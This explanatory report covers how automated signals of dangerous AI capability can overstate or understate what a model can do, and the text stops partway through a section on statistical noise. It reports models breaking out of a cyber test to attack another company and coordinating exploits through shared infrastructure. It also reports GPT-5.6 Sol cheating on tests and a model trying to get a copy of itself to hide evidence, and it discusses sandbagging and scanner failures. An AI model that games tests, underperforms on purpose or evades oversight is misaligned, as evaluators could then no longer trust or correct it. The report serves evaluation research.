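# Interpreting noisy automated signals of dangerous AI capability

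## What are automated signals of dangerous capability, and what do they decide?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into a computer network or making a dangerous virus. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. Much of the evidence comes from automated signals, which are machine-produced indicators of what a model can do. For example, a program marks the model's answers against a key, a script checks whether a simulated attack reached its goal, or a second AI model grades what the first one did. Some signals indicate an ability the model lacks, and others fail to indicate one it has. Developers still rely on them, in part, to decide which safeguards a model needs and who may use it.

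### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, calls a skill dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive skill may not meet this definition. A model could explain uranium enrichment very well without supplying centrifuges, which are the main constraint. Hacking is different because the whole operation happens on computers and expertise is a large part of what an attacker lacks.

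A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards are due. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has two. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while "Critical" capability could open pathways that did not exist before. Each level carries its own commitment. Under the 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards while still in development, whether or not anyone plans to release it. (The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

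These judgements affect which safeguards a model gets and who can use it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards before release. Two months later, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

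A developer may also act without concluding that a model has the capability. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*.

Capability also differs from propensity, which is how a model tends to behave when it has the choice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety eval" for tests of propensity and distinguishes them from tests of specific capabilities. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may still have all the knowledge needed to help.

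### The main kinds of signal

The simplest signal is a score on a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of difficult questions about virology and laboratory work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on this test, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

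Other tests have the model work as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to try next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building one such test, a simulated company network named Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model started with network access but no login, and had to recover the password hash (the scrambled form of a stored password) of the administrator of the company's research systems. A script can score this test by checking whether the recovered string matches. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

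Many outputs can't be checked against a single right answer, so evaluators use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes its own tool of this kind. Three reviewer models read the transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test. Each rates its confidence that a given kind of behaviour occurred, from 1 to 10, and the tool averages the scores. In NIST's published results, an average of 5 or more counted as a detection. This tool is used to detect cheating on tests, but a judge of harmful answers can work the same way.

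A transcript scanner is a program that searches these records for a specific feature and flags any record that contains it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes several, including a text search for the error "command not found", which finds runs where the agent tried to use a hacking tool that wasn't installed. A failed run with that flag is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. Other scanners use a language model to detect refusals, or remarks suggesting that the model suspected a test. The results of these scanners depend partly on the quirks of the language model they use. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) reports that the choice of model for its scanner "proved consequential".

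Summary measures compress many results into one number. A time horizon, for example, is the length of task a model can complete at a fixed success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. Bengio and colleagues give a similar figure: by early 2026, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Such figures go out of date quickly. According to CSIS, AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months.

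### Why evaluators use them anyway

Nobody could read all the transcripts that evaluations produce. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, and the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens (fragments of words). NIST warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. For example, if one transcript in 200 contains cheating, a person who reads 20 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing any.

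Evaluators also have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days of testing before OpenAI released Astra, but got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators puts the time often needed at 20 business days or more. Four days is enough for automated tests but not for a laboratory trial with human volunteers.

Automated tests are also cheap to repeat. Once AISI had built Zero Energy, a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168, so the institute could test the model a dozen times and put an older model through the same test. Slower methods have faults too. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for one-off trials in more realistic conditions, which can catch what automated grading misses, but acknowledges that each trial typically has a sample size of one and that nobody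 can cleanly reproduce it. Most serious assessments therefore mix methods. SecureBio, for example, ran its benchmarks on GPT-6.2 Astra and also had virologists question the model by hand.

### From model to decision

Five links connect a model to a decision about it: elicitation, task, score, interpretation and action. Error can enter at any of them, and Zero Energy illustrates this for most of them.

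Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. With too little of it, they miss capabilities the model has. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least six of the eleven successes as failures. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model and little information about it, and that fuller access can reduce misses.

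A test task stands in for a real activity and can be easier or harder than it. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be harder to reach. No security staff monitored the network, and one standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. All three conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-run company. The task may have been harder than a real attack in other respects, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

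A checker then scores the agent's answer. If it only searches for the right word, it can pass an agent that wrote "it is not X" or listed every possibility. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists both among the faults that reading transcripts can expose. Even with a sound checker, evaluators must choose scoring rules, such as how to count refusals. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its virology scores. Under that rule, a model that refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right scores 60%. If refusals counted as wrong answers, it would score 36%. Both scores are valid, but a reader who confuses them will misread the result.

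Interpretation turns the score into a statement about the model. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that this step is always an inference, even when a benchmark result looks like a direct measurement, because it presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at a task. Careful people can disagree about the conclusion. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi recounts that one outside group found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities over its predecessor's, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. He guesses that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. People also misread test descriptions. Mathur applied the phrase "small, weakly defended network" to Zero Energy, but AISI had used it for an earlier and easier test.

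Instrument error is error already in the signal before anyone interprets it, whether from elicitation, the task or scoring. Interpreter error is error that a person or an AI system adds when drawing a conclusion from the signal.

The last step is acting on the signal, which can go wrong even when the signal was read correctly. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, which drew on one timeline of the incident, OpenAI had discovered some weeks earlier that models in training were using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits. The company patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their channel, which they later used in the attack. OpenAI responded better after SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters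 off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA order screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a variant that refused all of them.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose that evaluators apply one signal to 100 models, of which 20 really have some dangerous capability. The numbers are invented.

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Signal positive | 17 (correct) | 24 (false alarms) |
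| Signal negative | 3 (misses) | 56 (correct) |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

A false alarm is a signal that indicates a dangerous capability the model lacks, and a miss is a signal that fails to indicate one it has. Sensitivity is the probability that the signal is positive when the capability is present, here 17 out of 20, or 85%. Specificity is the probability that the signal is negative when the capability is absent, here 56 out of 80, or 70%. The prior is the probability we assign to a claim before seeing the result. Here, the prior that a model drawn at random from the hundred has the capability is 20%.

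Evaluators can usually make a given instrument more sensitive only by making it less specific. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a study of coding models that exploit faulty tests, instructs its AI judge to answer "cheating" whenever it is unsure. This should catch more cheats but also flag more honest runs as cheating. Raising the cut-off in NIST's tool from 5 to 8 would have the opposite effect.

The same two errors can occur on a single question. Jo and Wilson describe them with two terms from educational testing. The slip probability *s* is the chance that someone with the needed skills answers wrongly, and the guess probability *g* is the chance that someone without them answers correctly. If a correct answer counts as a positive signal, the question has a sensitivity of 1 − *s* and a specificity of 1 − *g*. For a model that picks blindly among four options, *g* is 25%, so one correct answer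 to such a question is only weak evidence of skill.

Nobody knows for certain which column a real model belongs in. The right column also depends on what "capability" means, and people use one score to support at least three different claims.

### Three claims that one score may have to support

The weakest claim is that the model can do the task at all, and one genuine success establishes it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy on its first try. For this claim, the other eleven runs were useful mainly as a check against a fluke or a fault in the test. Failures are much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed with the tools and budget AISI gave it, but it might have with more of either.

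A stronger claim is that the model does the thing at a given rate. A rate applies only to the configuration tested. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests run with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and warns that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them, with safeguards on. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company whose business is attacking safeguards, measures a different rate, the chance that one attempt gets past a model's protections. For GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse, it was 1.4%. Whether a low rate is reassuring depends on how easily someone can try again after failing. If attempts were independent, which is doubtful, someone who could make 50 of them unnoticed would have about an even chance of at least one success. A failed laboratory procedure is harder to repeat because it uses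 up materials and weeks of work.

Most people want to know whether the model would materially help a real attacker, and neither of the weaker claims establishes that. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. So a positive result that is correct for the simulated network can still be a false alarm for a well-defended company.

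There is some direct evidence of this gap in biology. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, that would imply a success rate of about 34% with the model. But writing a protocol doesn't show that someone can carry it out. In a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed the multi-stage work. However, that trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot establish how much GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 61% on the virology questions, would help a novice in the laboratory.

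## How can a signal overstate or understate what a model can do?

In June 2026, METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate and got three very different estimates (METR, 2026). The tasks were software problems that take a person from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

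METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result therefore depended on how METR scored the runs that involved cheating. Each interval below is roughly the range of values that fit the data.

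| How METR scored runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Scoring the cheating as failure means assuming that the model would have failed all of those runs if it had kept to the rules, and scoring it as success means assuming it would have passed them. The truth is probably in between, but that range is very wide, and the upper figure is well beyond the lengths at which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the runs out is less neutral than it sounds, because it left no data for several of the long tasks, which show where a strong model starts to fail. The interval therefore stretches to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Even 11.3 hours could be too high, because METR counted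 any cheating it failed to detect as success.

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The other scores came from OpenAI, whose model was under test. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

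METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate reflects the test as well as the model.

### What makes a signal overstate capability

A test overstates a model's ability if the model can get the answer without solving the problem. Sometimes the answer is in its training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from public software projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and passes if its change satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about what they remembered. For certain problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this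 when given only the problem's ID.

In a transcript, this kind of memory shows up as a fact the model couldn't have got from the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning shows it recalling that parameter from the software's release notes. Evaluators can check for leaks by asking for the solution without giving the problem, as OpenAI did. They can also write new problems and keep them private.

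A model's use of memorized information is harder to judge in a hacking test. In CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in web software, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a program by recalling a secret key written into its public source code. A human reviewer could not decide whether this was a fault in the test. It seems fair to count the break-in as evidence that the model could attack that program, since a real attacker could use the same public knowledge, but not as evidence that it can find a new flaw.

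The answer can also leak through the test environment. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues describe several cases from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce published research by running the original code. One task was to give the label of the orange line in a graph. The model could read the label in the plotting script without running the analysis. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the programmer's comments. Such leaks are fairly easy to confirm, because a transcript records which files the model opened.

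A model can open a file without inflating its score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor must establish that the test exposed a shortcut, that the model used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. They had an AI judge look for all three in 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, which uses problems from published papers, the judge found a misleading score in 331 of 494 passing runs (67%), mostly because the model had found the source paper and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source scored 0.85 on average, and the others 0.40. In a check against 53 transcripts that people had labelled, the judge caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions, so the true number may be higher. Most of the benchmarks had rates below 10%, and the judge found no misleading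 scores in several of them.

Lucky guesses can make a model look more capable than it is. Many CORE-Bench answers come from a small set of likely options, such as the colours of lines in a graph, and models sometimes guessed that a p-value was "<0.05" because papers often report that. In one task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, the answer was a single digit, and a model wrote a program that always printed the same number, which had a 10% chance of being right. That guess was wrong, but many evaluators count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, and ten independent guesses would have about a 65% chance of at least one success.

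A correct answer with no work leading up to it is a sign of a lucky guess. In its review of a set of hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) looked for transcripts with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have pointed to a guess or a broken grader, and found none. Evaluators can also run a program that only guesses and see how well it scores.

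Some models attack the scoring, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The attack can be hard to see because the final answer may look ordinary. In one case that Shao and colleagues constructed, a benchmark timed a program after a warm-up on the same inputs. The agent saved the answers during the warm-up, so the benchmark only measured how quickly the program could look them up. Saving results for reuse is normal programming practice, so a reader who didn't know how the timing worked would have seen nothing wrong.

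The most direct check is to remove the shortcut and run the test again. In another of their constructed cases, an agent had to work out from data which variables cause which others. The benchmark always listed causes before their effects, and an agent that used this order scored 0.639. Without it, the score was 0.018, so almost all of the apparent skill at causal reasoning came from the order of the list.

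Cheating can still be evidence of a different capability. A model that breaks into a scoring system has not shown that it can do the assigned task, but it has shown some skill at breaking into systems, which matters if the evaluators are worried about cyberattacks.

A lenient grader can cause a false alarm even if the model does nothing clever. In WildClawBench, another benchmark that Shao and colleagues audited, an empty submission received full marks. A reader can spot this problem by looking for pass marks next to blank or irrelevant answers. Evaluators can also catch it before testing any model by sending the grader blank answers and answers they know to be wrong.

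Finally, a test can work exactly as intended and still be easier than the real activity. The transcript will look normal, so evaluators have to examine the test's design to notice the difference. For instance, they would not learn from the runs that Zero Energy had no security staff. To find out how much the difference matters, they need evidence from something closer to the real activity, which in biology means putting people in a laboratory.

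### Do high biology scores mean real help?

AI models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks. But a benchmark question gives the model a clear problem, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem, describe it, judge the model's answer and carry it out by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the trial with 153 participants mentioned earlier, tested whether high scores translate into practical help. The participants had little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

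The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, had to work out which materials they needed, and could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, so success was slightly less common with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%.

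The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 9.1% and the ratio would have been about 1.4. So the trial doesn't show that AI had no effect, or that it had a large benefit. It is fairly strong evidence against a very large benefit, such as a tenfold increase, for these models and this kind of user.

Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, and the AI group did better on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing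 that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, which they had chosen in advance.

The participants' chats suggest why high scores did not carry over. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the cloning task required specific DNA sequences and reagents, which the models often got wrong. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the other group but was about equally likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

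About 95% of novices with AI did not finish this work, so a prediction from the 2025 benchmark scores that they usually would have finished was wrong. But newer models may make fewer mistakes with sequences and reagents, and a determined person could spend longer than eight weeks.

### What makes a signal understate capability

A test understates what a model can do if something other than lack of ability stops the model from passing, such as a missing software package, a dead website or a command that times out. The transcript may show the same error over and over, or a model that spends its time repairing the environment. Errors alone are weak evidence of a faulty environment, because good programmers cause them constantly and some tests make setup difficult on purpose. CORE-Bench, for example, leaves out software packages because installing them is part of the task. A better check is to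 run a solution known to be correct in the same environment. If that fails too, the environment is at fault.

The grader can also fail to run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) re-examined the stored records of two public leaderboards without rerunning any models. On one of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), models act as airline customer-service agents. HAL ran nine models with two kinds of supporting software, one designed for this benchmark and one for general use. Accuracy was 13 percentage points lower with the general software. A reader could have concluded that general-purpose agents are worse at this job.

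The benchmark only grades conversations that have formally ended, and the general software often ended them in a way that didn't count. HAL had graded 98% of conversations with the specialised software but only 51% of those with the general software, and had stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing ones under the benchmark's own rules, accuracy with the general software rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap with the specialised software. Some of the new passes show little ability, because the benchmark passes certain tasks as long as the agent leaves the database unchanged. But 23 of the ungraded conversations contained exactly the database change the task required.

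This fault is hard to see in any single transcript, but it can be found by counting how many runs the grader scored. Liu proposes publishing that fraction beside each result. Readers would have seen the problem from a label such as "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%". Liu also tried a regrading program on the second leaderboard's old records, but it rebuilt the simulated environment without some of the necessary tools. Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program still printed them as normal results.

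Liu studied only two leaderboards, and neither measures dangerous capability, so it's unclear how often this happens in tests that do. But a hacking test would have the same weakness if its scoring script ran only after the agent formally submitted an answer. The HAL team reproduced the errors Liu reported to them and added warnings to the leaderboard within about five weeks.

#### Refusals and giving up

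A model's refusals can be mistaken for inability. Wynne and Ududec of AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. In each task, the model had to find a hidden string and enter it with a submission tool. One model, called B4, used the tool 60,000 times in its 710 attempts. About 30% of its transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and B4 usually entered them into the submission tool. The grader counted each submitted refusal as a wrong answer.

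AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve the tasks the model had not attempted. How much refusals distort the score depends on how they are spread across tasks. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of its genuine attempts. It would have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten such attempts, and if it refused three of the ten, the chance would still be 79%. But if it refused all ten attempts at some tasks, those tasks would count as failures even if it could solve them.

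These refusals were easy to find from a chart of transcript lengths and to confirm by searching for the phrase "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Other models gave up less obviously. After an initial attempt, they stopped using their tools and produced only claims that the task was impossible, requests for the user's help or long farewell messages. A keyword search can miss this, but a falling rate of tool use combined with increasingly long messages is a good clue. Once evaluators know a model is refusing, they can change the prompt or ask the developer for a version without safeguards, as AISI later had for the Astra models.

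#### Correct answers that the grader rejects

CORE-Bench often requires an exact match without explaining the format. If the expected answer was "blue", a model that wrote "light blue" failed, and so did one that gave the matching colour code. Some tasks also didn't say how many decimal places to report. A transcript may show a sensible answer marked as wrong, or a model rereading the instructions and trying several formats. Evaluators can test for this by giving the grader correct answers in different forms.

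OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found the same problem in more complicated tests. The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details specific to one solution. For example, one test required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned, which made many correct solutions fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For one of these problems, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

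The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. Faulty problems are more likely to end up in such a group. The 138 problems are 27.6% of the benchmark, so the faulty ones among them make up about 16% of it. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the rest. SWE-bench Verified tests ordinary coding, so these figures don't apply to tests of hacking or biology.

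The benchmark's two kinds of fault also interact. Overly strict tests should lower scores, but a model that remembers the original fix knows the unstated details and can pass anyway. A rise in scores might then mean that newer models have seen more of the answers, and nobody can tell from the score alone. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken as well.

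#### Weak elicitation and small budgets

A model may also fail because evaluators gave it poor tools or instructions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw in how programs handle memory. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

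Transcripts can reveal some cases where a score understates what a model can do. AISI had set the reasoning models it tested to think hard before acting, but found that two of them barely used their reasoning mode. Three other models often wrote messages without using a tool, which triggered automatic prompts to continue and filled up their limited working memory. AISI thought different prompts might help. The natural check is to keep improving the tools and prompts and see whether the score keeps rising.

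Even if the score stops rising, someone else might find a better method. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to know when elicitation is good enough, and that a failed test therefore cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do. This is a serious problem if the worry is that an AI system will act on its own, because the system might use abilities that no evaluator found. They acknowledge that it matters less for misuse, because evaluators then only have to be better at elicitation than the people who might misuse the model. That is still difficult if those people work for a well-funded government, or have the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and can retrain it.

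Computing budgets cause a similar problem. AISI stopped each attempt in its 2025 study at 2.5 million tokens. By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used almost 30 times that many. The tasks were very different, so this doesn't mean the earlier limit was too low for its purpose. But a limit that is ample for one generation of models and tasks can be far too small for the next. A transcript that stops while the model is still making progress suggests that the limit was too low. Evaluators can rerun some of these attempts with a larger budget and see how many succeed.

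### How well can scanners find these faults?

Mohl and colleagues tested whether AI scanners could find four of these faults: leaked answers, guessing, ambiguous answer formats and broken tools. They gave the same instructions to two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rated the evidence for each fault from 0 to 3. A rating of 2 or more counted as a flag. Human reviewers graded 770 transcripts during development of the scanners and 742 for the final test. In this table, sensitivity is the share of faulty transcripts that the scanner flagged, and specificity is the share of sound transcripts that it did not flag.

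| Fault | GPT-5.4: sensitivity / specificity | Claude Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity / specificity | Flags by either model that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | 70% / 84% | 42% / 95% | 37% |
| Guessing | 93% / 86% | 44% / 94% | 58% |
| Ambiguous answer format | 25% / 97% | 45% / 89% | 30% |
| Broken tools | 74% / 89% | 17% / 92% | 15% |

The scanners were most useful for detecting guessing and least useful for detecting broken tools, where about six out of seven flags were wrong. Real tool faults were rare but ordinary command errors were common, and the scanners often confused the two. Some of these figures are very uncertain. Reviewers confirmed only ten cases of broken tools, so GPT-5.4's sensitivity to them, estimated at 74%, could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 100%.

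Accuracy also varied a lot between benchmarks, though the team had too few reviewed transcripts to measure it well for each one. On CORE-Bench, the scanners found real examples of leaked answers, guessing and ambiguous formats, but GPT-5.4 also treated deliberately missing software as a fault. In a customer-service benchmark, it mistook the customer's ordinary messages for leaked information. The result most relevant to dangerous capabilities came from CVE-Bench, where the scanners flagged almost every transcript for leaked answers, probably because hacking consists largely of finding information one isn't supposed to have. A scanner that works well on coding tests may therefore be nearly useless on hacking tests until someone adapts it.

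The human grades are imperfect too. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about what counted as a fault, and in the final test they could see the scanners' output, which may have made the scanners look more accurate than they were. Mohl and colleagues did little to optimise the scanners, and regard their results as a reasonable lower bound on what scanners can do.

A clean scan can still be informative if it covers enough transcripts. Suppose that 5% of transcripts contain a fault and that a human reader notices 80% of faults. The reader then has a 4% chance of finding a fault in each transcript, and about a 5% chance (0.96^75) of finding none in 75 transcripts. So 75 clean transcripts are fairly good evidence that the fault rate is below 5%. A scanner that detects only half of the faults would need about 120 clean transcripts to provide similar evidence.

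Scanners can't find a fault that leaves nothing in the transcript, such as an error in the scoring program. The transcript may also be wrong. Liu examined 2,334 records of airline conversations on HAL and found that 68% attributed actions to the agent that the grader had taken while checking the answer. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence of actions. A human or AI reading those records would have credited the agent with work it hadn't done.

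### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of tests

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model recognised that it was being tested for hacking ability, it could give poor answers, and its developer might then apply safeguards that are too weak. Barnett and Thiergart discuss this as a theoretical possibility but don't measure how often it happens.

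The most obvious sign of deliberate underperformance would be written reasoning that mentions being tested and includes a decision to do badly. Another would be an odd pattern of scores, such as a model failing questions about dangerous viruses but answering equally difficult questions about harmless ones. Neither sign is conclusive. A model might underperform deliberately without writing down its reasons, and developers sometimes remove dangerous material from training data, which could produce the same pattern of scores. This is why the suggestion that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on some biology tests is only a guess.

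One possible check is to train the model a little further on examples of the task and see whether its score rises by more than that amount of practice could explain. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work for skills that people already have, such as exploiting known types of security flaw. But it would not work for abilities that no human has, because nobody could write the training examples.

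A model can be aware that it is being tested without sandbagging. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show considerable awareness of its situation, but did not report that it had underperformed on purpose. Such awareness can lower or raise a score, because a model could use what it knows about its grader to fail convincingly or to cheat its way to a pass. GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to cheat.

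METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI avoids training its models to make that reasoning look better, which gives them less incentive to hide their intentions. METR thought more serious problems would probably have come to light in the same way. But OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release could not settle whether it had, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

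## How much of a result is chance?

Running the same evaluation twice usually gives two different scores, even if the model hasn't cheated. The evaluators may have picked tasks that happened to suit the model, the model may have done unusually well or badly on that run, or the grader may have been generous. Evaluators can estimate how much each kind of chance affects the score, and each needs a different remedy.

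### Tasks, runs and graders

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation "prediction noise". Averaging over several attempts at each task reduces it. Wang uses "data noise" for the luck of which tasks ended up in the test. Rerunning the same tasks neither reduces nor reveals it. A model that always gave the same answers would get an identical score on every run, but might have scored much lower on another, equally good set of tasks.

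Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how much reruns can help. It treats the *n* tasks in a test as a random sample from a very large pool of similar tasks. If the model attempts each task *K* times, the variance of its average score is

(V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n

Here V_tasks is how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks, and V_runs is how much its result on a typical task varies between attempts. More attempts per task shrink only the V_runs term, while more tasks shrink both terms.

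Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of passing a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so V_tasks is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. The standard error (the square root of the variance, and roughly the typical size of the error) is as follows.

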